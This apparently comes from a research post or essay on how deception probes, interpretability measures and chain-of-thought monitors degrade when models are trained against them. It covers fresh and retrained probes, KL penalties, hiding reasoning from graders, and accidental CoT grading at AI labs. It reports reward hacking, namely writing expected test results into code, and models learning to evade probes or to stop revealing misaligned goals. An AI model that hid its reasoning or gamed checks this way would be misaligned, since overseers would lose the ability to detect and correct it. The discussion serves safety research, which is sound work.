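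A measure can stop working even if it is held out of training. In preliminary experiments, Yudelson (2026), in *Held-out Monitors Sometimes Degrade, Even When Not Trained Against*, found that training against a language-model monitor can make a separate deception probe less accurate, and that training against the probe can make the monitor less accurate. Ordinary reinforcement learning can also degrade probes. Arike describes an experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues that rewarded a model for writing the expected test result into its code. The AUC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. Mowshowitz's rule would therefore not have preserved those probes, although it does rule out deliberately training against them.

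Interpretability research offers some measures that could be held out of training. Gao and colleagues judged their sparse models by circuit size and by whether people could predict the models' errors, and they optimised neither in training. A developer who rewarded models for people's ratings of their circuit diagrams could hold back a test in which different people predict the effect of disabling a component. The two measures would still miss some of the same problems if both depended on the same diagrams.

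### Frozen, fresh and repeatedly retrained probes

A developer can also protect the tool that reads the model, as *Features as Rewards* does with a frozen copy. A frozen copy would not work for an interpretability reward, which has to respond to changes in the trained model's internals.

Another safeguard is to train a fresh probe after the model has finished training. In the experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues, the general probes failed to detect the cheating, while a new probe trained on examples from the coding task detected it with an AUC of 1.00. The activations still contained the information, but in a different form. A fresh probe needs labelled examples of the behaviour, so it is most useful for problems that developers already know about.

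Nanda is more worried about training against a probe that the developer keeps retraining, for example every 100 steps. Training against a fixed probe only rewards the model for avoiding one particular pattern. If the probe keeps changing, the model scores best when no probe can detect its behaviour. Nanda expects this to eventually make the model hard to probe at all, although he also expects it to make the technique more effective.

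For a reward that favours readability, the pressure runs the other way. Let A(φ, θ) be how accurately a probe φ can read what a model with weights θ is doing. Retraining means choosing the best probe for the current model. A model under a penalty for detected behaviour, if it keeps the behaviour, gains by making even the best probe inaccurate, while a model under a reward for readability gains by making the best probe accurate:

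$$\min_\theta \max_\phi A(\phi, \theta) \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad \max_\theta \max_\phi A(\phi, \theta)$$

Regular retraining would therefore do less damage here than Nanda fears it would with penalties, and it would keep the score up to date as activations changed meaning. But A measures only whether a probe can recover information, and a network can make some facts very easy to recover while using them in ways nobody can follow.

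### Limiting how hard training optimises

Training on an imperfect score often helps before it does damage. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that a little training against a monitor of the model's written reasoning made the model more capable without increasing reward hacking, and that problems appeared only later. Developers can therefore try to stop early, lower the penalty weight or keep the model close to its starting point.

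Arike reports that in experiments with deception probes by Taufeeque and colleagues, raising both the KL penalty and the penalty for detected deception made honest behaviour more likely. With both high enough, all four models in the study passed as many tests as models that had never had an incentive to cheat. A higher detection penalty lowers the reward for detected deception, while the KL penalty helps because the honest starting model gives dishonest answers low probability. The KL penalty doesn't help an interpretability reward in this way, because a model's internals can change without changing the probability of any answer. The developer would have to limit the number of training steps, the weight λ or the change in the activations themselves.

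Developers could also postpone the risky training. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* proposes that a company evaluate a model before any training on interpretability, publish that version too, and trust the later version no more than the earlier one. This is meant to prevent a cycle in which ordinary training produces new bad behaviour and training on interpretability removes only what the tools can detect. But when a model is trained to be understandable, the earlier version would be harder to evaluate because it is more opaque.

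Filtering finished models, as in MacDermott's example, puts less pressure on a measure than training on it does, but the pressure accumulates with repeated filtering. If a developer studies why each model failed and adjusts the next training run, the test results begin to shape the models. Mowshowitz counts it as this kind of pressure whenever a monitor's findings are used in a way that affects a model. OpenAI accepted that even fixing flawed training tasks revealed by a monitor might have a slight effect, but said it had found no evidence of one.

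### Keeping written reasoning from graders

AI developers have gone furthest in protecting a model's written reasoning. As of September 2026, OpenAI's stated practice was to hide this reasoning from the automated graders that supply rewards, so that people and monitors could still learn from it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to avoid training reasoning to "look nice", all else being equal. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that reinforcement learning at the scale of the company's leading models did not appear to make their reasoning meaningfully harder to monitor.

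Hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough to keep it informative, because rewards that depend only on the final output can still affect it, according to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*. The paper proposes two countermeasures.

Developers also break the rule by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed the reasoning of several Claude models, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, to the training signal. One error went unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI reported a similar accident, in which a grader rated the reasoning in 1.5 per cent of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* questions how reassuring an unchanged average monitorability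 score is. If 1 in 1,000 training attempts had revealed a misaligned goal, the grader would have penalised such evidence in only 15 of every million attempts. That might teach a model to stop revealing the goal without changing its average score. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought this unlikely but could not share their reasons.

A developer who holds out an interpretability measure would need similar precautions. The reward's designers would have to avoid adjusting it in response to the held-out results, and someone would have to check that the training software never used those results.
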